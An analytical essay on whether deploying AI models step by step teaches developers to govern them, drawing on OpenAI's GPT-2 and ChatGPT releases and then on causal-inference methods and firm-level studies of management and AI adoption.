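# Does deploying advanced AI teach developers to govern it, or do well-governed developers deploy first?

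## What developers claim to learn by deploying AI

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger AI models and using what developers learn from each one to make the next safer. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The clearest statement of the case is its March 2025 web page, *How we think about safety and alignment*, where the company wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

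The argument depends on how one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or beat people at all mental work, to arrive. OpenAI used to picture a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the current model resembles the next one, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

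The company gives three reasons for releasing models step by step: it learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits. Only the first is about the developer itself, and it could be false even if the other two were true.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI first tried the method in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It had built four versions and worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. So it released the smallest (124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) in February, the next (355 million) in May, a third (774 million) in August and the full model (1.5 billion) in November. In OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that the gaps left time for risk analysis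 and that findings from smaller models informed decisions about larger ones.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

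By the end of 2022, OpenAI was calling this method iterative deployment, and it introduced ChatGPT as the latest step (OpenAI, 2022). The company said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its earlier models for text and code, had shaped the new safety measures, and it asked users to report problems it did not yet know about. Inside the company, the launch looked less like an organized experiment. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realize that ChatGPT had launched. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but a million came within five days. OpenAI did not plan a test on that scale, though it may still have learned a great deal from it.

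OpenAI has since repeated the claim with varying emphasis. In February 2023 it wrote that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right," and that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, though not its only safety strategy. He put more weight on society's adjustment to each level of AI than on what the company learns.

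Other developers reason similarly. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.7 with new safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and said that experience with them would help it prepare to release its stronger Mythos models broadly. Even Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder whose new company had planned to build superintelligence without releasing products along the way, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that incremental deployment now seemed more important. His main reason was that people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it, which again concerns society rather than the developer's skill.

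### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a coauthor of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting this history. OpenAI's 2025 page presents its caution over GPT-2 as a product of an older view that AGI would arrive all at once. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported Brundage's reply that none of the caution rested on that assumption. Brundage considered the release entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step.

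The record mostly supports Brundage. Solaiman and colleagues justified delaying GPT-2's release by the risk of misuse and the need for time to study it, and both reasons are consistent with expecting gradual progress. However, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that OpenAI first decided not to release the model and changed its stance in May, so the plan for a staged release may have developed along the way. Altman has since partly agreed with Brundage's account, calling the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

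In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the question of whether the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced by saying that nobody knew in early 2019 what the full model would do in the world. Releasing a model in stages lets the developer test the guess that nothing bad will happen, at a point when it can still stop. The test was not a mistake just because the guess turned out to be right. Mowshowitz also preserved an earlier version of OpenAI's page, which described the caution of that time as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The page now uses the milder "outsized."

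Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. If people who urge caution count as alarmists until they can produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, the default is to "just keep shipping." This is separate from whether deployment teaches anything, because a developer could learn a lot from every release and still owe the public good evidence of safety before the next one.

### Internal, limited and public deployment

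*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment decisions as decisions to release AI systems as models, applications or services. That leaves out a good deal of real use, because developers also put new models to work on their own code and research. It helps to separate three forms:

- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model for real work, as opposed to running tests on it.
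- Limited deployment: the developer gives access to outsiders it has chosen, such as research partners or vetted companies.
- Public deployment: anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, through a product or online service or by downloading its weights (the trained parameters themselves).

A developer can release one model in more than one of these forms. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It also released the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners.

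The form of release determines what the developer can observe and undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of use, block requests and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts staged access and controlled online services among the tools for reducing risk. Developers can also lose control of a hosted model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI released each public stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it had to learn about misuse by reading forums and talking to researchers.

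### What deployment is supposed to improve

Deployment is supposed to build safety capacity, which is an organization's ability to foresee, detect, correct and prevent harm from its models. This capacity consists of staff, tests, monitoring, procedures and the authority to stop. Outsiders can rarely see it directly, so they tend to judge developers by outcomes, published documents or spending, any of which can mislead.

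Safety outcomes are the harms and failures that occur, and they depend on the hazard and on luck as well as on a developer's capacity to govern its models. GPT-2's release turned out well even though OpenAI's capacity was weak. Its tool for spotting text from the full model had a detection rate of about 95 percent, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If spammers had used GPT-2 heavily, the company could not have identified their output reliably. They probably stayed away because the model was not yet much use to them.

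A developer can change its published safety documents without getting better at governing AI. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of edits to developers' safety frameworks, describes one developer that changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The new rule allows deployment only if validated measures reduce the risk to a moderate level. The framework's text doesn't show whether the developer had learned to build such measures or only wanted more freedom to release models.

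Money is also a poor guide, because developers may spend less than they promise and spending can overstate capacity. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on the risks of AI more capable than humans. Nolan recounted that half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune the company never delivered that computing power. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Whatever computing power the team received did not keep its experts together.

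### The claim in five premises

For deployment to make a developer better at safety, in a way that justifies the deployment, all of the following have to be true.

1. Real use reveals failures that tests miss. Users do things that no tester thought of, and test conditions never quite match working ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which limited internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had not caught. But Anthropic, in its first Risk Report, on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that the non-catastrophic problems it had seen in deployment had generally shown up in testing too. If that is typical, deployment adds less than OpenAI supposes, at least for the kinds of problem that Anthropic was able to see.

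2. The developer notices the failures and understands them. Complaints and usage records help with ordinary faults. They help less with people who hide what they are doing. Solaiman and colleagues could follow amateurs on public forums but acknowledged that skilled, well-funded groups, such as those that states sponsor, are very hard to observe.

3. The developer turns what it has learned into lasting practice. Repairing one model is not enough. The lesson has to become a test, a monitoring system or a rule that outlives the people who wrote it, and sometimes the lesson is to stop: Mowshowitz considers iterative deployment worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to do so. Anthropic argues that a company at the frontier is the best place to work out such practices, because the hard part is making them cheap enough to keep while competing. Competition can also wear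 them down. Leike said on leaving OpenAI that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

4. The practice still works on stronger models. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive." Anthropic treated its experience with Claude Opus 4.5 as a partial guide to Opus 4.6, and only because the two models differed moderately. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be like that. A new model might defeat the old safeguards and raise the cost of failure at the same time.

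5. The developer could not have learned the same things more safely without that deployment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that aircraft and the Linux operating system became reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Patel could think of no field that had made its products safe mainly by thinking about safety. This is a good argument against relying on theory alone. It is a weaker argument for public release, because a developer can also learn from its own staff and from selected partners. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the full GPT-2 before the public had it, and their work supplied much of what the company reported learning about that model. OpenAI also names secure testing, constrained environments and trusted users as options for models whose risks become unacceptable.

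Even if every premise holds, deployment can leave the world less safe, because the hazards a developer has to manage may grow faster than its capacity to manage them. In Mowshowitz's view, ChatGPT mainly set off a surge of use and investment in AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company.

### Rival explanations and what depends on them

Suppose that the developers with the most deployment behind them also have the best safety practices. Learning from deployment would explain it, but so would several other things:

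- Capable organizations may simply deploy first, and would have had good practices anyway.
- Size, money or law may drive both, as when the same revenue pays for product launches and for safety staff.
- Deployment and good practice may reinforce each other, for instance if the "flywheel" that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which users bring revenue and revenue pays for computing power and research, also pays for safety work that makes further releases possible.
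- The less careful developers may deploy first, which would make deployment look worse for safety than it is.

We can't tell from a simple comparison of developers whether deploying AI teaches them to govern it or well-governed developers deploy first, but the right decision about a finished model depends on which is true. If developers learn safety lessons from public use that they can't learn any other way, then holding a model back means missing those lessons, and a long delay may leave the developer less prepared for the next model. If well-governed developers merely release sooner, an early release exposes people to risk without making anyone more competent. If developers learn most of the lessons from internal or limited use, they should start there and widen access only after acting on what they find.

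Regulators have to decide how much credit to give a developer for past releases. One proposal in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is to base deployment decisions on a safety case, an argument with evidence that the chance of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while the model is in use. Past deployment could be part of that evidence, as when Anthropic used Opus 4.5 as evidence about Opus 4.6. But if deployment and good practice are linked because well-governed developers deploy first, having launched many models does not show that a developer has learned anything, and a regulator would do better to inspect its staff, tests, monitoring and power to stop a deployment.

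OpenAI has itself begun to ask for rules that apply before deployment. In August 2026, it called for changes to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in *An Alien Mind*. He wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A developer would have to clear such a bar before deploying the model, so whoever sets the bar would have to judge how far experience with older models applies to the new one.

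## Why a link between deployment and good practice does not show which came first

Economists call this problem endogeneity. A supposed cause is endogenous when the outcome also affects it, or when something else affects both. For example, education can raise a person's income, but income also affects how much education people get. Endogeneity is normal when organizations choose whether to adopt something, because their choice depends partly on what they expect to gain.

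### How a misleading link arises

In 1899 the statistician Udny Yule asked whether public assistance, or relief, was making more people in England poor. The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, from *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, repeats Yule's analysis with data on 32 places. Where the growth rate of relief was 10 percentage points higher, the growth rate of pauperism was about 7.5 points higher. Yule concluded that relief increased pauperism. But worsening poverty may have led local authorities to pay out more relief (reverse causation). A failing local economy could also have raised both (a common cause), and Yule did not control for economic conditions.

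Selection into adoption means that adopters already differed from non-adopters before they adopted. This difference can hide a real benefit as easily as it can create the appearance of one. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022) gives the example of job training. People who enroll tend to have less schooling and lower past earnings than people who don't, so they may earn less afterward even if the training helped.

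Survivorship bias arises when failed organizations vanish from the data. Suppose 100 developers release models cautiously and all score 50 for their safety practices. Another 100 release boldly, and half of them score 80 and half score 20, so both groups average 50. If the developers that score 20 then have serious accidents and close, a researcher who surveys the rest will find that the bold ones average 80 and the cautious ones 50. Bold release will seem to improve safety practices, although it made no difference on average. Hindsight also skews judgments, even when the data include the failed developers. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

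### What the observed gap contains

At any given time, each developer has one safety score it would get if it had deployed its models and another it would get if it hadn't. The causal effect of deployment is the difference between the two. Researchers can observe only one of these scores for each developer, so they compare different developers instead.

Three averages are enough to see what goes wrong:

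- A is the deployers' average score after deploying.
- B is the average score the same developers would have had without deploying.
- C is the average score of the developers that did not deploy.

The observed gap is A − C. Subtracting B and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the gap in two:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The difference in governance between developers that deployed advanced AI and those that did not has two parts. One is the causal effect of deployment, which is the difference between how well the deployers govern AI and how well they would have governed it had they not deployed. The other is selection, the gap between the two groups that would have existed anyway. Researchers can measure how well each group governs AI, but not how well the deployers would have done without deploying, so they can calculate the total difference but not how much of it comes from each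 part.

In the invented scores below, deployment adds exactly 5 points in both cases.

| | Better developers deploy | Worse developers deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers' score without deploying (B) | 60 | 35 |
| Deployers' score after deploying (A) | 65 | 40 |
| Other developers' score (C) | 40 | 50 |
| Causal effect (A − B) | +5 | +5 |
| Selection (B − C) | +20 | −15 |
| Observed gap (A − C) | +25 | −10 |

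Comparing developers that deploy with those that don't can make the benefit of deployment look five times its true size if the better developers are the ones deploying. The same comparison can make deployment look harmful when the worse developers deploy, even if it helped every developer that tried it. A bigger gap between the groups is not stronger evidence of an effect. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), selection bias can be arbitrarily large without randomization, especially if the outcome has no upper or lower limit.

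The problem is worse when adopters choose well. Causal Inference: The Mixtape describes a hypothetical perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and always picks the better treatment. The five surgery patients live 4.4 years longer on average than they would have with chemotherapy. Yet they live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, because the surgery patients would have lived 4.8 years less than the others if all ten had received chemotherapy. The observed gap is 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4 years, so surgery seems to shorten lives.

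The arithmetic also holds only if one organization's adoption does not affect the others' outcomes, which is doubtful for AI. When OpenAI published what it had learned from releasing GPT-2, developers that had released nothing could learn from it too. Such spillovers raise C and shrink the gap, so the whole industry could learn from deployment without any difference appearing between deployers and the rest.

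### Remedies, from weaker to stronger

Researchers have several ways to remove selection from the gap, and each depends on an assumption about why some organizations adopted and others did not. The order below is rough because, as Hull and colleagues point out, a simple comparison of trends can be more convincing than a sophisticated method that relies on an instrument of unclear origin.

A researcher who scores organizations before any of them adopts AI can see whether the later adopters already had better practices. Adoption cannot have caused practices that came before it, although organizations may have improved in preparation for it. Early scores do not rule out a common cause, which could have improved practices first and prompted adoption later.

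Researchers can then use controls or matching to compare adopters with non-adopters that were similar beforehand, for instance in size, revenue and staff. This removes the measured differences between them. It works only if comparable non-adopters exist and nothing unmeasured affects both the choice to adopt and the outcome. The controls also have to predate adoption. Revenue after a product launch partly results from the launch, so holding it constant would remove some of the effect.

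Robert LaLonde tested these methods in 1986 on a job-training program that had assigned people at random. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe the test and rerun it with modern tools. In the randomized comparison, training raised men's annual earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys. These men had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, before the training, while the trainees had earned about $3,000. With the new comparison groups, the then standard methods gave widely varying estimates, many of them large and negative.

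In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental estimate for a subset of the men by comparing the trainees only with survey respondents who resembled them. Imbens and Xu found that modern methods mostly give similar estimates once the groups are comparable. But when they applied such methods to earnings from before the program, which training could not have changed, the results generally pointed to hidden differences between the groups. Similar estimates from different methods are therefore weak evidence of a causal effect, because all the methods can miss the same variable.

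Rich data do not guarantee accurate causal estimates either. *Close Enough?* (2022) used 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook to test whether matching and machine learning could recover the true effects from the platform's user data. Neither method did so reliably. For one type of outcome, the estimated median effect of an advertisement was 83 percent with machine learning and 173 percent with matching.

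Fixed effects are a statistical method for comparing each organization with itself over time. They remove the influence of every lasting trait, including unmeasured ones such as a cautious founding culture, but not of anything that changes around the time of adoption, such as a new law or a new chief executive.

Recovery from a bad period is often mistaken for the effect of a change made during it. The economist Orley Ashenfelter found that trainees' earnings tended to fall shortly before they joined a training program. Part of the later rise was probably a return to normal, but a before-and-after comparison counts all of it as an effect of the training. Similarly, a developer that changes its release policy after its worst year could seem to benefit from the change even if it would have recovered anyway.

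**Difference-in-differences** subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. If the better developers in the table scored 50 before deploying and 65 afterward, while the others rose from 30 to 40, the estimate is (65 − 50) − (40 − 30) = 5, which is correct. The method removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend they share.

David Card and Alan Krueger used it to study New Jersey's minimum wage, which rose from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. They surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania before and after the change. Average full-time employment rose slightly in New Jersey and fell in Pennsylvania, so they found no sign that the higher wage had reduced employment.

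The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without adoption, an assumption known as parallel trends. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows what this requires. Without any assumptions about how organizations chose whether to adopt, parallel trends is guaranteed only if every organization's score would have changed by exactly the same amount, which is hardly ever plausible. If organizations chose only on the basis of lasting traits, it is enough that those traits were unrelated to the average trend. Even this weaker condition fails when developers deploy because they expect their safeguards to improve soon.

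Preparation causes a different error. If the deployers had gained 3 of their 5 points by hiring staff before the launch, their earlier score would have been 53 and the estimate would drop to 2. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that, in general, the estimate falls short by exactly the amount of the early change, if the groups would have moved in parallel had nobody planned to adopt. Checking whether the groups were already diverging doesn't fully settle the matter because, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains, an early divergence may reflect preparation, different underlying trends or both.

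An instrumental variable shifts adoption and affects the outcome only through adoption. Joshua Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery as an instrument for military service. The lottery assigned men numbers by birth date and exposed those with low numbers to conscription. Draft eligibility raised the share of men who served by about 15 percentage points. Angrist divided the earnings gap between eligible and ineligible men by the gap in their rates of service, and found that service had reduced earnings by about 15 percent.

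A good instrument removes selection bias, even from traits that nobody can see. It has to be as good as random, change some people's choices, and push no one in the opposite direction. The hardest condition to defend is that it affects the outcome only through adoption. If men fled the country to avoid the draft and earned less as a result, the lottery would have affected their earnings even though they never served. Researchers usually have to argue for this condition from knowledge of the setting, because the data rarely show whether it holds.

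A natural experiment is an outside event that determines who adopts for reasons unrelated to their quality. Researchers often use one as an instrument or to define the groups in a difference-in-differences study. In 1980 nearly 125,000 people left Cuba by boat, and Miami's labor force grew by 7 percent within months. Politics in Cuba had set off the migration, so Miami's job market could hardly have caused it. Card compared Miami with four similar cities and found that the migration had little effect on the wages or employment of local workers.

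An outside event takes the decision away from the organizations in the study, but the ones it affects may still differ from the rest. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, argues that natural experiments differ in kind from randomized trials because the researcher does not know how likely each unit was to receive the treatment. When Copenhagen tried out local government in four of its fifteen districts, the researcher had no control over the choice, but officials picked districts they considered representative instead of choosing at random.

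**Randomized trials.** Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, measured or not, so B − C is zero apart from chance. In the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine, 33 of 200,745 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, against 115 of 201,229 in the control group. A trial's results may still not hold in other settings, and spillovers between groups can blur the comparison. Participants may also ignore their assignment, in which case the researcher has to use it as an instrument. Nobody is likely to randomly assign frontier developers to release or withhold their models, so any test on them will probably have to rely on weaker designs.

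### Whom an instrument describes

Suppose a lottery offers developers free help with a public launch. Of every 100 developers, 30 would launch anyway, 50 would not launch even with help, and 20 would launch only if they won. The winners later score 1 point higher on safety practices than the losers on average, and the help affects those practices only by causing launches.

The whole difference must come from the 20 developers whose choice depended on the prize, because the other 80 do the same thing whether they win or lose. The difference is 1 point when averaged over the whole group, so the effect on those 20 averages 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points. Guido Imbens and Angrist proved the general result in 1994 and called this quantity the local average treatment effect. It does not measure the effect on the 30 eager developers, which always launch, or on the 50 reluctant ones, which never do. *The Econometrics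 of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that extending the result to such groups requires further assumptions.

Critics doubt that the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect on the people whose choice the instrument changed, is worth knowing. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) quotes the economist Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, object that nobody can identify these people and that many studies do not report what share of the population they make up. *Instrumental Variables* replies that these people are the only group for which the data credibly give an average effect.

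Whether that is enough depends on the decision. Angrist and Krueger estimated the return to schooling using the fact that birth dates affect how long some teenagers must stay in school. The teenagers whose schooling depended on this were at most 10 percent of the population. The result is useful for setting the minimum age for leaving school, but of little use for deciding whether to abolish college tuition, which would affect different people. Likewise, studying an event that pushed hesitant developers into releasing a model would help a regulator decide whether to encourage or delay such developers. It would be much less useful for learning what OpenAI, which would have released its models anyway, has learned from doing so. A study of another event, which affected other developers, could give a different answer even if both studies were sound. *Causal inference via implied interventions*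 (2025) makes the same point about instruments in general.

### When deployment and good practice raise each other's value

Even a correctly estimated average effect can mislead. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in which randomly chosen Kenyan business owners received an AI assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, and those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they acted on.

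Deployment could work the same way. If it raises the scores of half of all developers by 15 points and lowers the scores of the other half by 5, the average effect is a gain of 5 points, even though no developer's score rises by that amount.

One reason for such differences is complementarity. Activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, used the idea to explain why companies elsewhere often failed when they copied single features of Japanese business. Suppose that the net value to a developer of deploying models and monitoring them is as follows:

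| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | −2 |
| Deployment | −4 | +10 |

Monitoring lowers the developer's payoff by 2 if it has deployed nothing, but raises it by 14 if it has. Deployment lowers the payoff by 4 without monitoring and raises it by 12 with monitoring. Each activity therefore adds 16 to the payoff from the other. This symmetry holds for complements generally, so a push toward either one encourages both. Cheaper computing could lead a developer to deploy, which would make monitoring worthwhile. A law that required monitoring could equally make deployment worthwhile.

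So deployment can lead to good practice and good practice can lead to deployment, even in the same developer. Which came first in a particular case may depend only on whether something prompted the developer to deploy or to improve its practices first. The numbers in the table also measure value to the developer rather than safety for the public. Deployment can give a company a reason to buy monitoring without teaching it anything new about how to monitor well.

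Complementarity also makes half-measures look bad. In the table, a developer that starts with neither activity loses by adding just one, and might give up before trying both. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a study of European firms from 1992 to 1996, found a similar pattern. Piecemeal organizational changes brought little benefit, except for changes in information technology, while the few firms that adopted the full set performed well. But those firms may have been better to begin with, so the study can't show how much of their success came from the combination.

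*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows that a firm may adopt several practices together because a talented manager raises the return to each, even though none raises the return to the others. Several common tests can then be biased in the same direction. Athey and Stern's solution requires outside influences on the firm's choices that are unrelated to the firm's unobserved advantages. For AI developers, that would mean finding one event that changed how much they deployed and another that changed their safety practices.

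## Better-managed firms adopt technology sooner

There are too few AI developers for most of these methods, but thousands of ordinary firms buy and use AI, and statistical offices survey them. Some surveys score firms on structured management practices, such as tracking performance, setting targets and reviewing problems. Repeated surveys can show whether high-scoring firms go on to adopt AI sooner.

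### British firms before and after ChatGPT

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in two rounds of a British government survey in *More than just plug and play*. The 2020 round gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1, averaged from answers about how it responds to problems, which performance measures it tracks, how it sets targets and rewards people for meeting them, and how it trains, promotes and deals with staff. The 2023 round asked whether the firm used AI in its processes or methods.

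Half of the 7,525 firms that answered this question called AI "not applicable" to their business. The main analysis drops them, along with firms that had only tested AI or did not know. It compares firms that used AI with firms that considered it applicable but had not tried it. Incomplete answers reduced the sample further to 1,292 firms, about a third of which used AI.

Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, a firm with a management score of 1 in 2020 was about 26 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023 than a firm with a score of 0. Firms' scores usually differ by much less than 1, with a standard deviation of 0.163. A firm one standard deviation better managed than another was therefore about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI (0.263 × 0.163 ≈ 0.043).

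The raw scores are closer still. Firms that used AI in 2023 had averaged 0.610 in 2020, while the others had averaged 0.586. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI user would have outscored a randomly chosen non-user only about 54 percent of the time. The gap of 0.024 is a rough estimate of selection, and it is small but in the direction we would expect if better-managed firms adopt first.

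Performance tracking and targets were the parts of the score most closely related to AI use, with coefficients of 0.22 and 0.17. The coefficients for handling problems and for employment practices were below 0.10 and could easily be due to chance. Coyle and colleagues suggest that tracking gives departments a common way to judge whether an AI tool helps, and that targets make clear who has to do what by when. They also raise the possibility that firms already keen on monitoring their workers want AI so they can monitor them more.

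Firms that track a lot of numbers may simply have more data for AI to use. When the researchers controlled for how many kinds of data analysis a firm did, the coefficient for targets held up at 0.14, but the one for tracking fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. However, the data analysis question comes from the 2023 round, and using AI could have increased the number of kinds a firm reported. If so, the control removes some of the relationship it was meant to test.

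A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that good management is a better predictor of whether a firm tries AI than of whether it goes on to use it regularly. Better-managed firms were more likely to have tested or used AI. But among the 849 firms that had at least tested it, the better-managed ones were no more likely to use it regularly. The estimate is negative, but too imprecise to show a real difference. One possible explanation is that well-run firms are also quicker to drop a tool that disappoints them.

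### Did good management cause the adoption?

Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every source of endogeneity, but they think their design "lends some support to a causal interpretation," partly because they measured management two years before ChatGPT came out. However, the survey did not ask about AI until 2023, and the answers don't distinguish a firm that had used it since 2018 from one that had just started. In firms that adopted AI early, it could have come before the good management.

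Timing also doesn't rule out a common cause, such as an ambitious owner or a skilled workforce. The researchers matched firms in the top half of the management scores with similar firms in the bottom half, and found that AI use was 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the top half, depending on the method. But the survey did not measure ambition, so they could not match firms on it.

The management score and all the controls together explain only about 2 percent of the variation in AI use, which leaves plenty of room for unmeasured causes. Management may still affect adoption, because a real effect can be small compared with everything else that matters. But management is a poor guide to which particular firms will adopt AI.

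The study's best evidence against the common-cause objection is a comparison with other technologies. If some hidden quality made certain firms better at everything, their management scores should predict the use of every technology. In the main analysis, the scores predict the use of AI and, less than half as strongly, cloud computing (renting computing power and storage online). They do not predict the use of robotics, specialized software or specialized equipment.

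This result depends heavily on dropping the firms that called a technology "not applicable." The paper's appendix also reports what happens when those firms count as non-users:

| Technology | Users as a share of users and "applicable" non-users | Management coefficient, main analysis | Coefficient with "not applicable" counted as non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
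| Specialized software | 93% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Specialized equipment | 89% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Nearly every firm that had a use for specialized software already had some, so there was almost no variation in adoption for management to predict. Once the "not applicable" firms are added back, management predicts software use more strongly than AI use, in percentage points, which mostly undermines the claim that AI is special.

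There is a case for leaving out firms that answer "not applicable", because a firm with no possible use for a technology has not decided against it. But a badly managed firm may also give that answer because nobody there has looked into AI. Dropping such firms would hide some of the influence of management on adoption.

Robotics is the fairest comparison, because it was about as rare as AI among these firms and far from universal even where it applied. Management predicted AI use much better than it predicted robotics use on both counts. This is some evidence against a hidden quality that makes firms better at adopting every technology, but weaker evidence against one that helps mainly with digital technology, such as having managers who are comfortable with data.

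Coyle and colleagues offer another explanation, that AI was new and the other technologies were not. As a technology matures, it gets cheaper, suppliers make it easier to use and firms can copy each other, so a firm needs less organizational skill to adopt it. On this view, good management helps firms adopt whatever is new and uncertain, and its link with AI adoption should weaken as AI becomes routine. The link might weaken for ordinary firms but not for frontier developers, since each model they release is something nobody has used before.

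### An experiment in Indian textile plants

Testing whether better management leads to more use of technology requires improving management in firms chosen at random. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) did this by giving Indian textile plants free consulting from a large international firm. They worked with 17 companies near Mumbai and chose 14 plants to receive the full treatment and 6 to serve as controls.

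The consultants spent a month at every plant diagnosing its problems. At the treated plants they stayed for another four months to help managers adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording why machines broke down, reviewing defects daily and sorting the yarn. The treated plants went from using 26 percent of these practices to using 63 percent. The share used at the control plants rose by only 12 percentage points.

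Defects fell by about a third at the treated plants relative to the controls, yarn stocks fell by 16 percent, and output rose by about 5 percent. The researchers calculated from these changes that productivity had risen by 11 percent. In the published version of the study, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reported a first-year gain of 17 percent and said that the treated firms had opened more plants within three years.

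The 2011 paper also reports that the treated plants used computers for about 6 more hours a week, compared with an average of about 14 hours beforehand. Because the difference could be luck with so few firms, the researchers reshuffled which firms counted as treated and recalculated it many times. Only about 2 percent of the reshuffles gave a result as extreme as the real one. For a broader index of computerization, which also covered measures such as email and the number of computers, the figure was 8 percent.

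The researchers assigned the consulting at random, so an ambitious owner or a skilled workforce can't explain why the plants that received it used more technology. Better management caused the increase, apparently because a plant that wants to analyze its defects by shift, loom and design needs a way to store the records.

But this finding is narrower than the one about British firms and AI. The plants already averaged nearly three computers each and bought few new ones, so they mostly used a familiar technology more. Some of the 38 practices also involved entering data into a computer, so part of the increase in computer use was the treatment itself rather than a result of it. The experiment shows that good routines can create a need for technology that supports them, but not that well-managed firms are quicker to adopt new technology whose uses are still unclear.

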